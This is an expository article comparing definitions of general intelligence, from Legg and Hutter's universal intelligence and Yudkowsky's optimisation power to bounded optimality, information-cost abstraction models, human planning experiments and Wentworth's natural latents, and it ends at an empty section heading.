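# General intelligence as abstraction and black-box reasoning under limited computation

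## What the definition says and what it is set against

In AI research, general intelligence is the ability to do well on many kinds of problem, including kinds the problem-solver has never met before. Researchers disagree about what this ability consists of. One family of definitions, favoured by some writers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), treats it as a way of coping with limited computing power. A mind has far too little of it to work through the world in detail, so a generally intelligent mind gets by with coarse descriptions, incomplete plans, and tools whose workings it could not explain. The view has no single author, and the people who hold something like it emphasise different parts.

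Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two species share most of their DNA. Yet humans prove theorems, run law courts and land probes on Mars, and chimpanzees do none of these things. Natural selection cannot have prepared humans for each activity separately, because their distant ancestors did none of them. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare humans with animals that each have one speciality. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface. Humans have travelled faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal craft they designed themselves, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

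IQ tests, by contrast, measure how people differ from one another. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. Such a test might rank pigeons very well without showing what keeps them in the air.

### The four parts

The definition has four parts: zooming out, planning past gaps, using black boxes, and doing all three with limited computation. An ordinary errand can involve all four. Suppose the office manager of a laboratory in Leeds has to send an electron microscope to a partner laboratory in Nairobi. She has never shipped anything bigger than a parcel, knows nothing about electron optics, and has one afternoon to make the plan.

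She begins by zooming out to a coarser description of the journey, with five legs: crate, lorry, ship, lorry, installation. Each leg contains thousands of smaller movements that she never thinks about. Planning every movement would be hopeless, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. His example is planning a holiday as an exact sequence of 800 million muscle activations.

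She writes "customs" between the ship and the second lorry. She has no idea which forms Kenyan customs officers want, so this is a gap, a step whose details she does not yet know. She allows two weeks for it, makes a note to ask somebody, and books the second lorry. A planner who could not move past the gap would leave the rest of the journey unplanned.

The microscope is a black box to her because she deals only with what goes in and what comes out, without knowing how it works inside. She needs to know its weight, that it must stay dry and not tilt beyond a certain angle, and that it should produce a sharp image when somebody switches it on in Nairobi. The freight company is also a black box, which takes money and a crate in Leeds and delivers the crate to Mombasa. A gap and a black box both involve ignorance, but she has to fill the gap before the crate reaches the port, while she may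 never open the black box.

Abstraction and black-box reasoning are useful because computation is limited. With unlimited time and memory, she could simulate every particle of the microscope, the ship and the customs officers to find the best sequence of movements, and she would not need legs of the journey, notes to herself or tilt limits.

On this view, her performance is general because much of it was new to her. She had never heard of a tilt limit that morning, and by three o'clock she had used the idea to rule out a carrier. The same methods would work for moving a grand piano or getting a witness to a trial. A routing program that finds the cheapest path for parcels among known depots would easily beat her at routing parcels, but nobody could use it to move the piano. It is a narrow optimiser, which means it does extremely well in one domain and is useless outside it.

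### Ruthenis's version

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) is the closest thing to a developed statement of this view. Ruthenis mainly argues that alignment is harder than the big AI companies suppose, and bases the argument on an account of general intelligence. In this account, humans can imagine and model any mathematical object. They can also chunk objects, which means replacing a system of them with a single object that stands for the system's overall behaviour. For example, a long run of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. Chunking relieves working memory, so a person can reason about a system too complicated to hold in mind piece by piece.

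A chunk behaves differently from its parts. A ball follows different rules from the subatomic particles in it, and the rules of narrative have little to do with the rules of grammar. So a mind that has mastered one level has to work out how the objects at the next level behave before using them, because its old habits won't simply carry over. Ruthenis stresses that general intelligence includes the ability to take newly built objects and "fluidly incorporate them into problem-solving", without a long period of trial and error for each. The office manager's tilt limit is a small example of this ability.

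Ruthenis also explains why a mind would need such an ability. An agent is much smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. The world has regularities at many levels, so short summaries can still describe much of it. But the agent cannot know in advance what the objects at the next level will be like, whether it is moving to particle physics or to geopolitics, so it has to be ready to model anything.

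The account is weakest in its claim that a general intelligence can model anything. Ruthenis bases this claim on Turing-completeness, the ability of a system to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. As a commenter on the essay remarked, this property is very easy to achieve, and even computers with a single instruction have it. The ability to model anything in principle therefore cannot be what separates a person from a toy computer, though how much a person can model with limited memory and processing might be. Ruthenis treats these limits as merely quantitative and says pen and paper can ease them, but the essay's passages on chunking and working memory do more to explain human success than its appeal to universality does.

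Set against the four parts, the essay covers zooming out and limited computation fully. Black boxes are there by implication, since a person who reasons about a market through its overall behaviour is using one. Planning past gaps hardly appears; the nearest thing is a remark about staying "on-track" across environments and levels of abstraction. Ruthenis also adds something that the four parts do not contain. Every step of general reasoning, in this account, is a step towards some goal, though any goal will do. (Ruthenis further holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, which is a separate dispute.)

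### Success across all environments

The best-known rival definition does not refer to the mind's internal workings. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then expressed this mathematically.

An agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and chooses the next action. An environment, written μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess pays and a wrong one does not. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time; if they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change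 its guess. The goal needs no symbol of its own, because the rewards already fix it. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ over the whole future. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor in front of V is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts half as much as one that takes 19. The sigma adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in E.

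Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can count infinitely many environments equally. Legg and Hutter defend theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because the fact that examiners reward simple answers does not show that simple environments should dominate a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter also concede that program lengths depend on the programming language (the "reference machine", in their terms), and that changing it can change which of two agents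 scores higher, although they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

The broad rankings are more reliable. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it earns nearly all the available reward in one rather complex environment, which has a small weight, and almost none anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that keeps a table of which action has paid best after which observation and tries something random one time in ten. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to measure generality. They are much less sure about humans. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they allow that a person might not score so high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. The formula may therefore fail to reproduce the contrast between species that a theory of general intelligence has to explain.

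The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in earlier work. AIXI considers every environment in E, gives each a starting probability based on its simplicity, updates the probabilities as observations come in, works out all possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and even if it were, summing over possible futures would take too much computation. The measure itself has the same problem, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to find a substitute before they could build a practical test. AIXI is a useful limiting case for the four-part definition because it gets the top score with no need to zoom out, leave a gap or treat anything as a black box, since it can work through everything.

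Legg and Hutter knew that others wanted the definition to include limits on computation. They quote several, including Pei Wang, for whom intelligence is adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the definition doesn't need to mention the limits if they are an inescapable part of reality. If they are not, and somebody builds a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also argue that people don't normally judge intelligence by how few resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, it would be as intelligent as a human, and its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent.

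This is a good argument against defining intelligence as output per unit of computing power. It is weaker against the four-part definition, which uses limited computation to explain why abstraction is useful, not to score agents. Legg and Hutter want to measure how well an agent does, and they regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities produce success. The four-part definition proposes what those capacities are. Legg and Hutter fairly object that one such proposal, the psychologist Lewis Terman's "The ability to carry on abstract thinking", only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Anyone who defines general intelligence through abstraction therefore needs to explain abstraction without mentioning intelligence.

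### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky's measure is simpler and applies to processes of any kind, including natural selection. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he proposes to ask how small a target a process has hit. The recipe needs a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worse to better:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached}}{\text{number of all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

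Suppose a combination lock has 1,024 settings, only one of which opens it, and a process whose goal is to open the lock finds that setting. One outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one reached. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the process has shown 10 bits of optimisation power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which the process reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the process has shown 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the measure replaces this fraction with the probability of getting a result at least this good without an optimiser.

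The number depends only on the size of the target, so it can be higher for an easy task than for a hard one. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave Yudkowsky an example. The first task is to produce 10 million bits in which no two neighbours differ. A few lines of code can do this, but success scores 9,999,999 bits because only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. The second task is to produce 10 million bits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Composing a song is hard, but success scores lower because vastly more strings qualify.

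Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once. It would be harder than the second for a mind that tried strings at random and was told only yes or no for each. That is correct, and it also shows that the measure omits zooming out. A person zooms out by noticing that "all the same" settles 10 million separate choices, but noticing this adds nothing to the score.

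He never meant the bits alone to measure intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes machines like Deep Blue, which hits tiny targets but only on a chessboard. "Efficient" accounts for computation by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Without some such correction, natural selection would look highly intelligent, even though it has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, some 10<sup>44</sup> experiments, with which human engineers would have done far better.

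The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. If one mind gets 40 bits out of a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits out of two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind may well be much better designed. Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving" and instead proposed a ranking in which, of two minds with the same resources, the one that does better is more intelligent. This ranking may not allow comparisons between minds with different resources.

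### Competence and intelligence

Both rival definitions measure results, which depend on more than thinking. A person who loses both legs can reach fewer goals in most environments but is no less intelligent, and a person who inherits a fortune can reach more without becoming smarter. On this objection, the "ability to achieve goals" defines competence, which depends on senses, limbs, tools and money as well as intelligence. Under Yudkowsky's original post, Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, not because his brain alone is the best optimiser on Earth.

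Legg and Hutter's formula avoids more of this problem than their informal sentence does, though not all of it. The agent in the formula is only a rule for choosing actions, so its legs can be counted as part of the environment, and losing them then changes the test but not the agent. Optimisation power doesn't allow this separation, because it is a property of an outcome and of everything that helped to bring it about, including a bank account.

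The four-part definition concerns how an agent thinks, so it should exclude physical abilities and money, but these still affect the result when the agent relies on black boxes. The microscope reaches Nairobi because a freight company exists. The office manager deserves credit for choosing the company, knowing what to hand over, and fitting the company's part of the journey to the next leg, but not for the ship. A record of what an agent has achieved reflects both its thinking and its tools. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change the tools while keeping the mind fixed, or give different minds the same tools.

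### The missing theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among those who rely most on the idea of generality, acknowledge that "there isn't yet a mature formal theory" of it. They say loosely that one mind is more general than another if it predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they don't know how to quantify environments and challenges in a way that would make this a definition. They cite Legg and Hutter's formula in a note on the word "universal", but don't adopt it as the missing theory.

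They argue from examples instead. Deep Blue could play chess but not even checkers. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could also be applied to chess and Atari video games, but not to fetching milk from the shop. They conclude that generality comes in degrees and should be judged by how much a system can learn, not how much it knows. The AI researcher François Chollet has built this idea into his own definition.

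Their most useful example concerns two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises her routes: left on Third Street, left at the second stoplight, right into the hardware store's parking lot. Beth studies a map. Beth takes longer to plan each journey, and Alice may well be faster on the routes she has memorised. But Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid rush-hour traffic, and even begin to design the streets of another town. The map leaves out nearly everything about the streets it covers, yet Beth can use it for errands she hadn't thought of when she learned it.

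## Why limited computation makes abstraction necessary

People use maps because they cannot remember everything about a town. A mind with unlimited time and memory would not need a map, because it could simulate every route in full detail and choose the best. A summary could not improve on that choice, because any rule for acting on a summary is also a rule for acting on the full details while ignoring most of them. The best rule that can use all the details is therefore at least as good.

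This holds only if thinking takes no time. If Beth needs a week to find the perfect route to the hardware store, a decent route that she finds in a minute is better. Only the rules she can carry out in time are then worth comparing, and many of those operate on summaries.

A limit on computation therefore changes which agents a definition ranks highest. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but the limit excludes it because no computer can run it. Which agent ranks highest instead depends on how the definition imposes the limit.

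### Putting the limit into the definition

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A pocket calculator has all the knowledge and time its sums require, so by this definition it is not intelligent, even if it gets every sum right. People rarely have enough knowledge or time. In his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang points out that a person's answer to the same problem often changes over the years, because the person learned it from experience and keeps learning.

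Wang also objects to first studying an agent that has too little knowledge but unlimited time, and adding the time limit later. He argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that lack of knowledge and lack of time are aspects of a single problem, so solving them one at a time may not work. AIXI illustrates his concern, because its way of handling ignorance works only with unlimited computation.

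A system could adapt under a severe shortage of resources and still achieve very little. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, therefore recommends giving somewhat more weight to success at tasks, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

Stuart Russell judged agents by their success and treated limited computation as a constraint on the designer's problem. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian complained that AI had adopted a standard of rationality that no machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But working out that action takes time. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Deciding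 first how long to think about a move also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move.

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to look for the best program instead of the best action:

$$V(l_{\text{best}}) \ge V(l) \quad \text{for every program } l \text{ that the machine can run}$$

V(l) is the average utility that results when the machine runs program l, with each environment the agent may face weighted by its probability. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program with the highest V. Some program always meets this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs. A small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one of those will have the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

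For an easier case, Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that reads addresses on letters and has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Its program can use several decision procedures, each treated as a black box with only two properties, its running time and the average quality of its answers. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program runs only the 2-second procedure if the deadline is 3 seconds, and only the 7-second procedure if it is 8 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, running all three from fastest to slowest gives an average quality of 0.25, while running only the 7-second procedure gives 0.21.

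Another way to account for limited computation is to divide an agent's performance by the resources it uses. Goertzel has proposed a measure that does this, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which adds up how well an agent achieves many goals in many environments and gives more weight to the goals and environments that matter more. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) reviews this measure along with several decades of his other work on defining and building general AI.

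Robin Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky's ratio applies here, because a ratio can favor an agent that attempts very little. An agent that scores 0.2 with one unit of computing gets a ratio of 0.2, and an agent that scores 0.9 with ten units gets 0.09. The first agent is rated more than twice as intelligent, even if it could never do any better with another nine units. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by fixing the machine and considering only the best result achievable on it. Goertzel denies that any single number captures intelligence, and he counts joy, growth and choice alongside skill at achieving goals. He thinks agents with limited resources manage to be general through "cognitive synergy", in which different learning processes share their intermediate results and help one another when they get stuck.

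None of these definitions mentions abstraction. Russell and Subramanian deliberately leave open whether an agent reasons, or even thinks, and they expect that the best program may be neither elegant nor illuminating. If the set of environments is narrow enough, a few fixed heuristics may be the best program for a small machine. Limited computation makes abstraction worthwhile when the agent also faces more situations than it can handle separately.

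### Categories from a price on information

Tim Genewein and three colleagues showed how that can happen. In the model of Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, an agent meets a situation w, which has probability p(w), and takes an action a with probability p(a | w). The best policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{w,a} p(w)\,p(a\mid w)\,U(w,a)\;-\;\lambda\, I(W;A)$$

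The sum is the expected utility, where U(w, a) is the value of taking action a in situation w. I(W; A) is the mutual information between situation and action, which is the average number of bits an onlooker could learn about the situation by seeing what the agent did. It is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing, and 2 bits for an agent with a separate response to each of four equally likely situations. λ (lambda) is the amount of utility subtracted for each bit.

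Suppose a switchboard operator takes calls about four equally common problems: a wrong bill, a late refund, a dead line and a slow connection. Each problem has a specialist who always solves it, which is worth 1. A billing desk solves either of the billing problems three times out of four, and a technical desk does the same for the other two, so sending a caller to the right desk is worth 0.75. A caller who reaches the wrong specialist or desk gets no help, which is worth 0. Each yes-or-no question the operator asks gives her one bit of information and subtracts λ from the value of the call.

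She needs two questions to identify the exact problem, so using the specialists nets 1 − 2λ. To choose a desk, she needs to ask only whether the call is about money, which nets 0.75 − λ. If she asks nothing and sends everybody to billing, she picks the right desk half the time and nets 0.375.

| What the operator finds out | Bits | Net at λ = 0.1 | Net at λ = 0.3 | Net at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
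| The exact problem | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Billing or technical | 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The specialists are the best choice when λ is below 0.25, and no question is worth asking when λ is above 0.375. Between those values, she does best to ask one question and treat a wrong bill and a late refund as the same thing. She could tell them apart, but the benefit would not justify the extra effort.

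This comparison covers only deterministic policies, in which she always does the same thing with the same kind of call. The best policies in this model generally involve chance, and they have the form

$$p(a\mid w)=\frac{p(a)\,2^{\,U(w,a)/\lambda}}{Z(w)}$$

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent favours actions with a high payoff in the present situation, and favours them more strongly when the penalty per bit is low. At a penalty of 0.3 per bit, the operator does best by choosing the right desk about 85 per cent of the time. That takes only 0.39 bits and gives a net payoff of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for asking the full question. If she can act by chance in this way, she should stop using the specialists at a penalty of about 0.28. Above that, she should always use the desks, choosing between them less accurately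 as the penalty rises.

Genewein and colleagues simulated a larger case, a shop's recommender system that sees which of 13 products a customer has bought and suggests another. The ideal companion product, such as cream for strawberries, is worth 3 units. The best seller in the same category (fruit) is worth 2.2, and the best seller in the wider group (food and cooking) is worth 1.6. As they reduced the penalty for processing information, the system's best policy went from the same recommendation for every customer to one for each broad group, then one for each narrower category, and finally one for each product. The policy changed in jumps, and between jumps the system kept the same set of recommendations but matched them to customers more reliably.

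In another simulation, the agent is an animal that judges the size of other animals and then ambushes, stalks or flees. It hunts insects and rodents, and is hunted by big cats. Distinguishing one size of cat from another has no benefit, because the right response to all of them is to run. When the researchers put a heavy penalty on the computation used to choose an action, the agent stopped using different hunting methods for insects and rodents. The most efficient way for it to perceive the animals was then to sort them into just two categories, predator and prey, based on how it could respond to them rather than how similar they looked.

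These results show that a limit on information is enough to make categories worthwhile, but not that the limit must come from computation. As Genewein and colleagues note, noisy sensors or clumsy limbs restrict the flow of information from situation to action just as limited computing power does, so an agent with unlimited computing power and bad eyesight might also group situations together.

The model also lacks much of what the four-part definition requires. The researchers supplied the list of possible actions, including "recommend the best seller in this category", so the agent learned how to group situations but did not invent any new actions. The groups suit one utility function, and the researchers left it to later work to test whether they would help with a different task. The standard method for finding the groups evaluates every combination of situation and action, which is the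 kind of exhaustive work that a limited agent needs to avoid.

### What people leave out when they plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people make a similar trade between usefulness and simplicity (*Nature* published the study in 2022). Their participants steered a dot through mazes on a computer screen. The theory was that people don't plan with the whole maze in mind. They first choose which obstacles to think about, and then plan as if the others were not there. The value of a simplified maze is

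$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

VOR stands for "value of representation", and c is the set of obstacles the planner keeps in mind. π<sub>c</sub> is the best plan for a maze containing only those obstacles, and U(π<sub>c</sub>) is how well that plan works in the real maze, with 1 subtracted for every step. |c| is the number of obstacles in c, so keeping one more obstacle in mind lowers VOR by as much as taking one more step. The formula has the same form as Genewein and colleagues' trade-off, with the number of obstacles in place of the number of bits.

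In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes. Every maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles, which changed from maze to maze. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The model assigned each obstacle a probability that a good planner would keep it in mind. When that probability was one standard deviation higher, reported awareness was 0.13 higher. The effect was almost as large (0.115) among 162 other people for whom the obstacles vanished after the first step, so they had to plan the whole route in advance.

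People might instead remember whatever was near their path. To separate the two explanations, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but affected which route was best. They replaced the awareness ratings with a harder test for 78 of the participants, who saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's probability nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

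Other groups took the same memory tests without planning anything. Some had looked at the mazes as patterns while waiting for a red dot, and others had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered, the model's coefficient for correct recall fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58, while its coefficient for awareness ratings in the same mazes fell from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of what people report about their awareness may therefore come from looking at the maze and moving through it, and the recall test is better evidence for the theory.

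Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors, including two based on the idea that people search promising routes step by step and notice whatever gets in the way. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path taken predicted awareness better than the model did. In the recall test, removing the model worsened the statistical fit by 112 points on the AIC, a standard measure, while removing the next most useful predictor worsened it by 6. In two more experiments, with 346 people, participants could see an obstacle only by moving the mouse over it. They tended to uncover the obstacles that the model picked out, and to look at them for longer.

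This is good evidence that people simplify a problem while planning and choose the simplification to suit the goal. But it covers only one kind of abstraction. Participants ignored some obstacles in a maze, but the model did not allow for combining several obstacles into a new object, as Ruthenis's chunking requires.

The experiments also leave open how people find a good simplification without much computation. With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible sets of obstacles to keep in mind. The researchers' program solved the maze for each set before choosing one, which is far more work than solving the original maze once. The researchers say they do not mean this as a description of what people do. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that needs less computation. Their model starts simulating with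 hardly anything represented, searches where the simulation is heading, and adds an object only when it finds one that matters for the next part. It represents only a small share of the objects but still makes useful predictions. A planner like this builds one simplification as it goes, so it never has to compare complete ones.

### General at which tasks, and on what budget

All these results depend on conditions outside the agent. A different deadline changes which mail-sorting program is best, and a different penalty per bit changes whether the category "billing problem" is worth using. The best categories also depend on how often each situation occurs. Genewein and colleagues simulated a hospital that sorts patients into three groups. When all the diseases were equally common, the best system had one group for heart disease and two for lung disease, but when heart disease became more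 common, it had two for heart disease and one for lung disease.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, bases an objection on this kind of dependence. Majumdar argues that calling a system general, or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), means nothing until the speaker has specified a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for computation, memory, data, time and tool use. The proof is that, unless an agent does equally well at every task, one can choose one distribution made up of tasks it does well and another made up of tasks it does badly, and the agent will count as general under the first but not the second.

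Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. If a general agent must succeed on at least 95 per cent of tasks, replacing a little more than 5 per cent of any distribution with a task the agent fails will disqualify it, even though most of the tasks are unchanged. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If an agent succeeds on 99 per cent of tasks, changing less than 4 per cent of the distribution cannot bring it below 95.

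The more basic point, that generality is relative to tasks and budgets, is correct. A defender of the four-part definition can accept it and state the tasks and budgets. Majumdar allows this, and even allows a class of distributions instead of just one, if the speaker names the class. "Any office job that a person can learn in a month, with a month to learn it" is somewhat vague but testable. Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors", but that criticism applies only to forecasts that don't specify the tasks.

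Some comparisons don't need an exact budget. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program whose answer is at least as good as another's at every moment is at least as good under any deadline. They also construct programs that are close to optimal under any time constraint, meaning that each would match the best possible program if it ran on a machine faster by some fixed factor. These results still assume a particular kind of machine and task, but they don't depend on a particular deadline. An agent that beats another on every task in a wide class, at every budget, is more capable across that class however one weights the tasks. For many pairs of agents, neither beats the other so consistently, and which one is more capable depends on the weights.

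Majumdar also appeals to the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible task. But almost all of those tasks have no pattern to learn, so abstraction would not help with them. The four-part definition is meant for a world with regularities at many levels, which is the kind Ruthenis assumes and the kind people live in.

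The defender's best answer is that general intelligence concerns how an agent performs after its tasks change. A system may score well on one distribution of tasks because its heuristics suit that distribution. An agent that can build new abstractions may do worse at first when the tasks change, but it should improve once it has had time to study them. The defender must still say which changes count and how long the agent gets to study. The office manager in Leeds had an afternoon to learn about tilt limits, but with ten minutes, she might have done no better than the parcel-routing program.

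## How a system can be described without its details

A tilt limit leaves out the microscope's lenses, vacuum pump and wiring. The office manager could plan with it because none of those things affected which lorry she should hire. Zooming out replaces many detailed states of a system with one summary, which a planner can use to answer any question that has the same answer in all of those states.

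A street map of New York City, the example in *Public Static*, omits potholes, water mains, building facades and stoplights. Reading the map gives the same answer as walking the streets for many questions about distance or whether one can get from one corner to another, but it is useless for finding a pothole. A good summary omits a lot and still answers many questions, but someone has to decide which questions it should answer. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, keeps whatever could matter to something far away. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, keep whatever affects the reward.

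### Information that still matters far away

A person who types 4+3 into a computer can predict the 7 on the screen without knowing any of the voltages in the processor. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* explains that this is possible because the exact voltages affect nothing more than a few microns away, except through the high-level information they carry, which here is the sum. Wentworth treats this as the general pattern, in which abstracting from a part of the world means keeping the information about it that is still relevant at a distance.

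Wentworth's telephone theorem, which he describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, is that the only information that stays relevant through a long enough chain of steps is information that each step conserves almost perfectly. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them, so information about a distant event has to pass through everything in between. Similarly, in the children's game of telephone, each child who passes on a whisper can garble it, and no child can restore what an earlier one lost.

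Distance here can mean the number of boundaries between two things. Wentworth imagines a series of closed boundaries, one inside another, where whatever is inside a boundary can affect the outside only through that boundary. A system's summary can also depend on direction. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the house would have a different summary along each beam.

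Information that travels far also tends to be repeated in many places. For example, you can measure how fast one patch of a metal gear is turning and predict the motion of all the other patches. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses this repetition to identify good abstractions, and sketches a proof that this is equivalent to identifying them by how far their information travels.

### Two conditions and a coin

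Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn these ideas into two conditions. A latent, in statistics, is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people do observe. Suppose a system has two parts, X₁ and X₂, and Λ is a proposed summary. (It has nothing to do with the λ that stood for a price per bit.) The conditions are

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

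$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon$$

The top line is mediation, which means that the parts are independent given the summary. Once you know Λ, looking at one part tells you nothing more about the other. The bottom line is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out the summary, at least nearly. H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits about the summary still missing after you examine X₁, and ε (epsilon) is a small permitted error. A summary that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it and chunks that are far apart share no other information.

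Suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, and every bias from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at the start. A single flip gives almost no information about the bias, so treating each flip as a separate part works poorly. Wentworth and Lorell meet the same problem with 1,000 rolls of a die and get better results by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the second 500 as the other. If the coin flips are divided the same way, someone who sees 350 heads in the first half should expect roughly 350 in the second. The halves share about 3.4 bits of information, and a good summary should account for those bits and be recoverable from either half alone.

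| Summary | Shared bits it fails to explain | Bits missing if one has only the second half |
|---|---|---|
| The complete record of the first half | 0 | about 360 |
| The share of heads in the first half, to within a ten-point band | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Whether heads or tails won the first half | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| No summary | 3.4 | 0 |

The complete record explains everything the halves share, but it also contains the order of the heads and tails, which cannot be determined from the second half. Knowing only which side came up more often is too crude, because it groups a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time with one that does so 95 per cent of the time. The ten-point band is a compromise that roughly meets both conditions. More flips would not remove the need for a compromise, because they would make it possible to identify narrower bands but would also make smaller differences in bias useful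 for predicting the other half. The errors in meeting the two conditions would stay about the same size while the halves shared more information.

Wentworth and Lorell work out one case exactly, with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. Someone who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about which side came up more often in the other. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair. With any other coin, the same side almost certainly comes up more often in both batches.

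### Translating one mind's concepts into another's

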